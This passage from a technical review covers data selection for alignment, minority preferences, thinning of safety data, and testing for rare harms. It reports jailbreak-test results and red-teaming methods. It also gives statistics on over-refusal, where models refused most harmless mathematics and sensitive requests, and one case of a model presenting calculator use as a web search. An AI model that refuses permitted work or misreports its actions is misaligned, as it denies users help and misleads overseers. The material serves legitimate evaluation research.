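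Training on disagreements alone gave very poor results overall. The model learned where a country differs from the general model but lost much of what they have in common. Weighting fixed this, and with the OpenAssistant model the result was slightly better than training on all the data. The choice of pairs also mattered. In a separate comparison, Oh and colleagues' filter reached 63.7%, while a random subset of the same size, weighted in the same way, reached 60.3%. With Tülu 3, the filter didn't help.

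The weighting is based on the assumption that strong disagreement with the general model is more likely to be an error or an extreme view than a real cultural difference. That may often be true, but the method therefore preserves mild differences while reducing the influence of the strongest ones. It also requires knowing each rater's country, and a national average can hide minorities within the country. All the training data was in English, so it is weak evidence of what people in Chile or Mexico prefer in Spanish.

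### Giving each group its share of the votes

A view can also be scarce because few of the people who hold it became raters. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, correct for this with sortition, the lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 PRISM raters, they drew a panel of 145 that approximately matched the US adult population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained one assistant on only the panel's choices and another on all the raters' choices, weighting each rater by the probability of being drawn. These weights are corrective, like the importance weights described earlier.

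GPT-5.2 judged which assistant's answers better followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. The panel-trained assistant beat one trained on all the data without weights 61.8% of the time, and the weighted version beat it 52.0% of the time.

Representation alone can't explain why the panel did so much better, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the panel loss averaged over all possible panels. They trained on only one panel, which may have done well by chance. They also trained on the panel's 5,737 pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full 57,750, though shorter training narrowed the lead only modestly. The 52.0% is probably the better guide to what representation itself achieves.

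Sortition protects groups that are under-represented among raters, but it doesn't stop the majority from outvoting them. A view held by 20% of the population gets about 20% of the votes, and the reward model then pools those votes as before. The method also needs seven personal facts about every rater, which few preference datasets record. Even with PRISM, only 56 of the 145 panellists who stood in for American adults were in the US study group.

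### Separate baselines in reinforcement learning

Minority preferences can also lose influence during reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same prompt. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare it instead with the past rewards of users who have similar preferences:

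(reward − group's past mean) / group's past standard deviation.

If a group's answers average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer that gets 0.4 is one standard deviation above average and scores +1. The same answer would look poor if it were compared with an average of 0.8 from users who are easier to please.

In the paper's equations, though, ordinary training already compares attempts for the same user and prompt, so it wouldn't mix the two groups' rewards in this way. The benefit may instead come from prompts where every attempt earns the same reward, since these still provide a training signal when the baseline is the group's past rewards.

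The clearest results come from film recommendation rather than an assistant's alignment data. Wang and colleagues' method raised accuracy at predicting the next film a user watched from 71.9% to 75.7%, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 12.5 points to 11.3. A competing method reached 75.3% but widened the gap to 23.2 points. Wang and colleagues' method doesn't need demographic data, because software can group users by their profiles or past behaviour. The groups have to be meaningful, since assigning people to them at random removed the gain.

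### When no response expresses the minority view

Raters can only choose among the responses a team shows them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday chatbot requests, and asked 21 language models to answer the same requests. People's preferences varied widely within every country, while the models' English answers nearly all reflected secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four responses to a request independently, on average 15% of these sets included one that reflected traditional values. If 20% of raters prefer such answers, at most 3% of choices can reflect that preference, even before filtering.

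The remedy is to ask one model to write four responses that represent diverse values in a single output. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Models also learned preferences much more easily from the varied responses. After fine-tuning, their answers reflected a chosen set of values better than the original model's 70–90% of the time, whereas models trained on independently written responses had barely moved towards those values. Because a language model chose the preferred responses, the experiment tests whether the data can convey a preference, not whether real raters would supply it.

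A team can write varied candidates without knowing anything about the raters, but to learn who prefers which response, it still needs labels that it can trace to individuals. Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset keeps each rater's choices separate, and at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts. A team could run an agreement filter on the real votes for those prompts and see whose choices it removes.

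## Does thinning safety data weaken responses to rare harms?

A team can discard most of its safety examples and still train a model that refuses the great majority of harmful requests. The effect on rare harms is less certain, because nobody seems to have pruned safety data by utility score and reported the results for each type of harm. The closest experiments suggest that training on some types of harm partly protects against types missing from the data.

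### Why selectors may drop safety examples

A safety example pairs a harmful or sensitive prompt with a safe response, which is often a refusal. These examples are usually a small share of the pool, and any one kind of harm is a small share of those. Suppose 2% of a pool of 100,000 examples concern safety, and 1% of those, or 20 examples, concern covert poisoning. A random cut to 10% keeps two of the 20 on average and has a 12% chance of keeping none. If the cut instead keeps the highest-scoring 10%, and safety examples score half a standard deviation below everything else, as the rare group did in the first cutoff example, about 3.8% of them are kept and the chance of losing all 20 rises to about 46%.

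Safety examples also do little to raise a model's scores on capability benchmarks and can lower them. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, fine-tuned two reasoning models on 40,000 safety examples, and both models lost at least two points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If a selector's validation set contains only tests like this, the selector can give safety examples negative scores.

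*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removes some layers from language models, then repairs the models by training them on several pools of data. An automatic planner that divided this training among the pools gave no share to safety data. The original version of one model, Qwen, refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Dividing the training evenly restored both kinds of refusal, but with the planner's mixture the model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Removing layers had already weakened the refusals, so leaving out the safety data mainly prevented their recovery.

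Refusals also tend to be short, so a judge that rewards detail can score them lower. But Zeng and colleagues' quality selector favoured refusals, and LESS tended to favour short answers.

### 700 examples instead of 40,000

The best evidence that thinning does little harm comes from Yin and colleagues, who cut their 40,000 examples to 700. They kept those on which the model's internal signs of refusal faded most between its reasoning and its answer. The table shows how often two models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers on two tests.

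| Safety examples used | JailbreakBench (8B / 7B) | WildJailbreak (8B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
| About 21,600, chosen by keyword rules | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% |
| About 5,600, chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| 700, chosen by the fading of refusal | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

The 700 examples prevented at least two thirds of the harmful answers in every column. Yin and colleagues call this comparable to training on all the data, which is reasonable when compared with a model that had no safety training. But models trained on the 700 examples still gave harmful answers two to six times as often as models trained on all the data. They did lose less ability, dropping 1.0 and 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 2.0 and 2.5. There was no comparison with 700 random examples, so it's unclear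 how much the choice of examples mattered.

### What an average can hide

The remaining failures could all involve one type of harm. As Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten groups based on OpenAI's usage policies. If the groups are equal in size, a 5% failure rate could mean the model failed on half the requests in one group and none in the others. Ten requests per group are also too few to detect anything but a large loss. Yin and colleagues don't break down their results by type of harm. Their other test, WildJailbreak, comes from the same collection as the training examples, so it probably includes few harms that the collection lacks.

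Failures sometimes cluster in one category. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) made models safer by removing some of their weights, without changing the training data. On HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 137 across six categories to 7, all in misinformation.

A weak category can also drop out of the average. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) left copyright requests out of its HarmBench results because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them, likely because, according to the paper, its training data had no decent copyright examples.

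Reporting each category separately helps only if the categories are narrow enough. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports the safety of OpenAI's models in four categories, one of which, "illicit", could contain dozens of rare harms. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) divides dangerous medical requests alone into ten kinds, including covert poisoning, drug interactions and illegal organ harvesting, and tests each with 110 prompts. A prompt can also contain nothing openly harmful but lead to harm if someone acts on the answer, and *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) includes 100 prompts of this kind.

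Yin and colleagues' score may favour familiar harms. It relies on a detector trained to recognise refusals using AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions on five topics, whereas the WildGuardMix safety dataset covers 13 kinds of risk. If the detector doesn't respond to an unfamiliar harm, that example gets a low score and is removed. This is only a possibility, and the detector did work well on JailbreakBench, which was not used to train it.

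### Balancing or removing types of harm

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, came closest to testing selection by harm category. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary demonstrations plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They chose the safety examples in one of three ways: at random, in equal numbers from each harm category, or by taking the most typical examples of each category. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to get around refusals.

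| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced by category | Most typical of each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 48.1% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 28.6% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 23.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 8.7% |

Balancing the categories helped a little at each of these sizes, though the gains were mostly within the margin of error. Typical examples did much better than random ones when there were only 100, but worse when there were 500 or more. Perhaps a few typical examples are enough to teach a model the general idea of refusing, and after that it learns more from unusual ones. Sorscher and colleagues found a similar switch between easy and hard images. Each result for typical examples comes from a single run. All the figures are also averages over many harms, so they don't show whether balancing protected the rarest categories.

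Pham and colleagues also give a reason to keep safety sets small. As they added examples, the safety gains shrank and the models refused more harmless requests.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that locate things in pictures and should refuse some requests to do so. It removed whole kinds of safety data, without using a utility score. A model trained on directly harmful requests alone refused 73.4% of requests in a test of bias. A model trained on bias-related requests alone refused 78.5% of directly harmful requests in one test but 25.6% in another.

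The form of the request mattered too. Training models to refuse harmful questions about pictures barely increased how often they refused harmful requests to locate something. Training on requests to locate things improved refusals of both kinds. A selector that keeps every harm category can therefore still create a gap if it drops one form of request.

Results from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) fit the idea that models are less well protected against rare harms. The paper sorted training and test prompts by type of harm. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the rate of harmful responses was 29.7%, compared with 16.5% in the others. The rare categories may also be harder for other reasons, so the shortage of data may not explain the whole gap.

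A staged training curriculum cut these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. A rare category can therefore improve a lot with few examples, although the rare categories together still failed about 1.7 times as often as the others. This gap was easier to see because rare categories made up 39% of the test prompts, compared with the 14% they would have made up if the test had matched the training mix.

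### Quality is a poor stand-in for safety

Filtering data for quality can leave most of the harmful text in place. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested quality filters on pretraining data, using sentences from web pages that mention named people. A classifier trained to recognise pages like those that Reddit users recommend removed 45% of the sentences but left 69.3% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The enrichment ratio for flagged sentences is 69.3/55, or 1.26, so they made up a larger share of the data after filtering than before. A classifier based on Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences and left about 90% of the flagged ones.

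Many flagged sentences were probably harmless, since the phrases that most often triggered one of the word lists included "married to". The toxicity classifiers also disagreed, and one flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. As a side effect, filters aimed directly at harm tended to remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. One word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

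Good safety examples in alignment data often contain harmful requests, so a filter that removes anything harmful could remove these examples too. A general quality score may not reflect whether the response is safe.

### Which harmless requests a model refuses

Thinning can also remove the harmless examples that keep a model from refusing too much. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned models on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The harmless examples were either about 22,000 Alpaca demonstrations or 248 examples based on the harmful requests. GPT-4o had rewritten each harmful request to remove only the harm. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. The table shows results for a Llama 3 model that originally refused very little.

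| Test | Before training | With 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

This training probably exaggerates the effect, since an assistant that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems would be useless. The ranking was similar for a Qwen model and for two other training methods, including reinforcement learning. However, the matched examples led the model to answer harmful requests more often.

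Refusals depended heavily on how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. When GPT-4o rewrote the harmless examples to be less similar, refusals of general requests rose from 21.1% to between 54% and 61%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to about 4%. The choice of harmless examples therefore affects which harmless requests a model will refuse. A selector could easily discard the most useful examples, because they look like near-duplicates of the harmful requests and do little to improve capability test scores.

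### Who loses most from safety training

Safety training can also reduce helpfulness more for speakers of some languages than for others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with versions without safety training, using harmless requests that look sensitive. Another model judged which answers were more helpful. Against Gemma 3, the version without safety training had a win rate of 17.5% in English and 38.6% in Thai, so safety training made answers less helpful more often in Thai.

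Yoon and colleagues tested four models in five languages besides English. In 13 of the 20 combinations of model and language, safety training reduced helpfulness more than it did in English. In nine of those 13, it also did less to prevent harmful answers, by one to six percentage points. The difference in lost helpfulness depended heavily on the model. On average, the loss was 19.3 points larger than in English for Gemma 3 and 10.9 points larger for Qwen2.5. It was almost the same as in English for Llama 3.3, and Qwen3 lost more helpfulness in English than in the other languages.

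On ordinary requests, the gap shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so the gap seems to come mainly from how these models handle sensitive subjects. Much of the loss came from less informative answers, which a count of refusals would not include.

The experiment shows that some languages start at a disadvantage. Although it didn't test data selection, a selector that removed the few sensitive but harmless examples in those languages could plausibly increase that disadvantage.

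### Adding missing cases with templates

A team can create more examples of rare harms instead of protecting the few it has. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 2,500 harmful English prompts into about 1.8 million variants in 44 languages. A language model first replaces the words that make a prompt harmful with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance". It then translates the remaining text and fills the blanks with harmful terms, harmless ones, or the names of local groups and events. Other models check the results. Removing the harmful words before translation helps because well-aligned models often refuse to translate harmful prompts.

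Tests in English alone would have missed some of the gaps this data can fill. One Olmo model answered none of HarmBench's original English requests but 13.7% of the translated versions. Replacing generic terms with local names, while keeping the rest of the wording fixed, also exposed different failures. The two versions caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that caused a failure in either version did so in both.

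Neuwinger and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on these examples mixed with general instructions, and then applied direct preference optimisation. The table shows results before and after both steps. The first two columns of results are averages over many languages.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% / 1.4% | 10.3% / 6.3% | 63.3% / 51.4% |
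| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% / 2.9% | 2.7% / 19.8% | 83.0% / 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 5.3% | 84.0% / 68.5% |

Languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it, which is good evidence that refusals transfer between languages. The loss in mathematics is large, though Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions they mixed in caused part of it. Some of the refusals counted as over-refusals may have been appropriate, because safety experts in a small study agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

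Templates add more languages and wordings, but they can't add a kind of harm that the original prompts lack. They create up to 15 harmful variants of each prompt in each language. If a team prunes its data after this step, a selector that penalises redundancy could remove most of these variants.

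## How can a team detect the loss and prevent it?

A team can detect the loss by training one model on the selected data and another on a random subset of the same size, then comparing how well they serve each group. It can often prevent the loss by reserving a small share of the selected examples for rare groups. Both steps are harder when nobody has labelled the groups, and no selection rule helps a group that is missing from the original data pool.

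Average scores are a poor way to detect the loss. Suppose a model gets 80% right on a test of 5,000 questions, 1% of them from a rare group. If accuracy on that group falls from 80% to 60%, the average falls by only 0.2 points. The test's standard error is about 0.6 points, so chance often moves the average by more. Even separate scores for each group may not reliably show the drop, because the rare group has only 50 questions. If two models are tested on different sets of 50, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 18 points either way.

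### How many questions a test needs

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many questions a test needs to detect a given difference. If two models answer separate sets of questions, each needs roughly

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the models' true accuracies. The 7.84 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

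A team needs far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, because a hard question is then hard for both. The table shows how many rare-group questions a team would need. The last column assumes that the worse model still gets 3% of the questions right that the better one gets wrong.

| Fall in the group's accuracy | Separate questions | Same questions |
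|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 45 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 120 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 340 |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 | 1,560 |

A random sample would need 34,000 questions to include 340 from a group that makes up 1% of users. Collecting 340 from each group requires fewer questions. If the team also wants an overall average, it can weight each group's score by the group's share of users.

Rewording existing questions adds less information to a test than writing new ones. If a model's results on different versions of a question have a correlation of 0.5, then 500 items made from 50 questions in ten versions each are worth about 91 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small, so the true errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

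Detecting rare harms takes much larger tests. If a model doesn't fail in n independent trials, a team can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 requests, the team needs about 30,000 requests without a failure. To tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 2 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000 requests for each model. The grader also has to be extremely accurate. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure, so people need to check the answers it flags.

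### Auditing a selector

Before selecting data, the team should write down which groups it will audit, including languages, dialects, kinds of request and kinds of harm. A team that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if selection changed nothing. *evalci* includes standard corrections for testing many groups. One of them requires the clearest of the 20 differences to meet a 0.25% threshold, which nearly doubles the number of questions each group needs.

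The team then runs the selector and reports each group's retention rate and enrichment ratio, along with the raw counts. This takes no training. If a 10% budget keeps 10 of 334 Kannada examples, chance is very unlikely to be the reason, because random selection would keep about 33, give or take 5 or 6. With very small groups, such as the 20 poisoning examples, the counts can't show whether the score caused the loss, because random selection can lose them all too. Either way, the model doesn't train on the lost examples.

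Next, the team trains one model on the selected data and another on a random subset of the same size. If it has enough compute, it also trains a third on the full pool. Suppose a group's accuracy is 80% with the full pool, 74% with the random subset and 65% with the selected data. Having less data then accounts for six points of the loss, and the selector's choices account for nine. Selecting more data could recover the six points, but recovering the nine requires a different selector. Random subsets contain different rare examples, so the team should train a separate model on each of several subsets.

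Finally, the team compares the models on the same questions and reports a confidence interval for each group's change in accuracy. The interval matters more than whether the change is statistically significant. If the measured change is −3 points, with an interval from −9 to +3, the model may have become much worse for that group, but the test was too small to confirm it.

### Who writes the questions and marks the answers

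Ideally, speakers of a language or dialect write the test prompts. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes a cheaper alternative. The auditor collects realistic prompts, rewrites them in several dialects using software based on linguists' records, and compares the quality of a chatbot's answers across dialects.

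An audit tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts. Among questions about a particular product, Rufus gave wrong answers to 6% of the 108 prompts that included a form of "to be" and 69% of 36 otherwise identical prompts without one, such as "This jacket machine washable?" Singaporean English and African American Language commonly leave out the verb. The failure was so large that 36 prompts were enough to expose it. The audit can't show whether data selection caused it, because Amazon's training data isn't public.

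Rewritten prompts only approximate how people write. The software left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged, and it altered some Appalachian English ones so heavily that Harvey and colleagues had to discard and regenerate them. They caution that showing bias against text in a dialect, as such an audit does, isn't the same as showing bias against its speakers. They also advise against asking a language model to write the dialect, because models tend to exaggerate its features.

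Automatic judges are another weak point. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, had native speakers rate pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, then asked models to rate the same answers. When GPT-4.1 rated each answer separately, its scores matched people's preferences, including ties, only 42% of the time. When it saw both answers together, agreement rose to 59%. A judge trained on the human ratings agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But when Whitehouse and colleagues used one of their trained judges to improve another model, automatic judges rated the improvement higher than human raters did. A team that relies on a model judge should show it the two models' answers side by side and have native speakers check a sample of its judgments in each language.

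### Failures too rare to sample directly

Developers can also test a new model on real conversations before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes the old model's reply from recent conversations, has the new model write a replacement, and measures how often the replacements contain misbehavior. The predicted rates of misbehavior were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rates after release.

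*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports one much larger error. Its simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and changes that large matter most to a team that has just changed its training data.

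This method can easily miss failures that affect only a rare group. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If Kannada speakers send 0.3% of messages and a failure affects one in 1,000 of theirs, it occurs about once in 333,000 messages overall. A separate sample of Kannada conversations would make the failure much easier to find. But no sample of past conversations includes people who stopped using the assistant because it served them badly.

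A team can use a small test to forecast failures that have not yet happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test prompt will produce a bad answer, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. For example, if p is 0.01% for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring −ln p to 3.9, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should have a p of about 2%.

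When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts can change depending on which prompts are in the test set. They also rest on the assumption that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, so a team can't use an English test set to forecast the risk for prompts in Kannada.

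Asking each question only once can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Olmo 3 7B. The model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of them when asked once, but to 17.9% at least once when asked 10,000 times. Their more efficient method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Tests for rare harms should therefore include requests phrased as rare users would phrase them.

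A team can also test risky prompts more often than they occur in real use, then correct for the difference with importance weights. If messages that hint at an overdose are 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure on such a message counts for a thousandth as much. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes this kind of weighted testing and extrapolation as the usual ways to estimate rare risks.

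Every such estimate depends on the mix of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used randomly generated prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the estimates to compare models, not as the rates that users will experience.

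### Groups that nobody has labelled

Many dialects and unusual requests have no reliable labels, and labelling errors make a loss look smaller than it is. If only 45% of the messages labelled as a dialect are really in it, and accuracy falls by 20 points on those but stays the same on the rest, the measured fall is nine points.

A team without labels can cluster similar examples instead, but the clusters can miss dialect speakers entirely, and some will score poorly by chance. Suppose a team divides 10,000 test questions into 500 clusters of 20, and the model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. The worst cluster will probably score about 50%. To rule out such chance results, the team can use half its questions to find weak clusters and the other half to check them.

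Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, divide conversations more finely. They train a small network, without labels, to represent each conversation by a few active features, which they call concepts, out of a large set. A conversation can have several concepts, so one about cooking that is written in a dialect could in principle count under both cooking and the dialect. A team could report retention rates by concept. But Cui and colleagues didn't test whether any concept corresponds to a dialect or a group of users.

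Asking people about themselves gives better labels but puts their privacy at risk. The seven personal facts that Sana and colleagues' method needs, for example, could together identify someone even without a name. The risk is greatest for members of small groups, the people the audit is meant to protect. A team can limit this risk by recruiting paid volunteers for the test set, asking only them for personal details, and publishing only totals. The team then doesn't need to know who wrote the training examples. It can show that a group is badly served, but not how many of that group's examples the selector removed.

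### Minimum quotas

The simplest remedy is to guarantee each group a minimum number of examples, which for a small group can mean changing very little of the selected data. In the earlier hypothetical pool, selection with a 10% budget kept 76 rare examples, where random selection would have kept 200. Restoring the group to 200 means replacing 124 of the 10,000 kept examples, or 1.2%.

The average quality score of the kept data barely changes either, falling by less than 0.004 standard deviations. The majority examples that the team gives up all score just above the cutoff of 1.27. If the team replaces them with the highest-scoring rare examples available, the lowest of those scores 0.78. If the score underrates the rare group, the true loss of quality is even smaller and may be zero.

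Quotas use more of the data budget as the number of groups rises. Fifty groups with a quota of 200 each would use up a whole budget of 10,000 examples. So would a quota of 10 for every combination of 50 languages and 20 kinds of request. A team therefore has to decide which groups need protection.

Quotas can also force a team to keep poor examples. In the worst of the Luxembourgish collections that Philippy and colleagues checked, a quota would have kept almost nothing useful. Someone who speaks the language can check a quota of 200 examples by hand in a day or two. When DRoP filled its quotas for images, choosing a group's examples at random worked much better than taking the highest-scoring ones. Random choice is also safer when the scorer handles a group's language poorly.

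### Sampling languages by size

Teams with many languages often use a formula instead of separate quotas. They sample each language in proportion to its number of examples raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 keeps the original proportions, and a power of 0 gives every language an equal share. The table shows the result for three languages.

| Examples in the pool | Power of 1 | Power of 0.5 | Power of 0.3 | Power of 0 |
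|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 90% | 70% | 57% | 33% |
| 90,000 | 9% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 7% | 15% | 33% |

The formula increases a small language's share by repeating its examples. If the team draws 100,000 examples with a power of 0.3, it uses each of the smallest language's 10,000 examples about 1.5 times. If it draws a million, it uses each of them about 15 times and leaves more than a third of the largest language's examples unused.

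Too much repetition makes a model memorise the examples instead of learning the language, as Li and colleagues saw when they repeated Romanian translation data. A team can guard against this by holding back some examples in each language and stopping training when performance on them gets worse. Similarly, in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) trained on Slovene demonstrations for three epochs but kept the version from the second, based on its loss on held-out data. Averaging performance over all languages wouldn't work as well, because the model might still be improving on the largest language after it had begun to overfit on the smallest.

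Sampling by size gives the selected data a sensible balance of languages only if the team applies its quality cutoff within each language. If the team first applies a single cutoff to the whole pool, each language's share depends on how many of its examples remain, so a language cut from 334 examples to 10 gets a share based on 10.

### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation changes the training itself. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest,

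max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, each group has a weight, and after every training step the algorithm multiplies that weight by exp(η · L_g) and rescales all the weights to add up to one. The constant η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, η is 0.1 and one group's loss stays higher than the other's by 1. After 20 steps its weight is e² or about 7.4 times as large, which gives it 88% of the total.

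The evidence for this method comes mainly from classifiers, not assistants, and it doesn't clearly show that the extra complexity helps. Idrissi and colleagues found that simply balancing the groups did about as well as more elaborate methods. Zhai and colleagues' proof that such weights have no lasting effect usually doesn't apply here, because alignment runs are too short.

Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose the model has to choose between two answers, and 20% of one group's labels are wrong at random. Unless the model memorises the errors, its average loss on that group can't fall below about 0.5. If its loss on a clean group is 0.1, the noisy group's weight grows relative to the clean group's by a factor of about 55 every 100 steps when η is 0.1. The model then spends most of its training on labels it can't predict.

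Differences between languages can cause the same trouble even without errors, because some languages are harder to predict per token than others. A team can reduce this by comparing each group's loss with that of a reference model trained on the same group, and giving more weight to the groups with the most room for improvement. Either version needs a group label for every training example.

### Rewarding examples that add something new

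Submodular selection works without group labels. It scores a whole set of examples instead of scoring each one separately, and an example adds less to a set that already contains similar ones. Formally, a score f is submodular if, whenever set A is part of a larger set B,

f(A with x) − f(A) ≥ f(B with x) − f(B)

for any new example x. A simple case is to add up the square roots of the number of examples on each topic. The first example on a topic adds 1 to the total and the 101st adds about 0.05. An example on an untouched topic can therefore win a place even if its quality score is well below average.

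Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, apply this idea to influence scores. They add demonstrations one at a time, always taking the one with the highest value of

relevance − 2λ · (total similarity to the examples already chosen).

Relevance is an example's total influence on a validation set, and λ sets the penalty for redundancy. With λ at 0.05, an example with a relevance of 10 and a total similarity of 40 scores 6. One with a relevance of 8 and a total similarity of 10 scores 7, so the method selects it first.

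The table shows MMLU scores for Llama 2 7B trained on subsets of about 270,000 demonstrations. Training on the full dataset gave a score of 51.6. The training data for the last column also included up to ten synthetic examples.

| Budget | Random | Highest influence (LESS) | Influence with redundancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.5% | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

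The advantage over LESS tripled as the budget shrank, which makes sense because redundant examples take up a larger share of a small budget. Zhao and colleagues also saw gains on TydiQA, which covers nine languages, but they report only the average across them.

Results depend on the details of the score. Zhao and colleagues also tried facility location, a submodular score that counts each validation example as covered once the kept data contains something close to it. After about ten selections, every validation example was covered, so the remaining choices were effectively random. The resulting model did worse than one trained on the examples with the highest influence. Their own method did worse when λ was very large, because it chose examples that were unlike the others but taught the model little. At the small λ that worked best, relevance still dominates, so a group missing from the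 validation set gets little protection.

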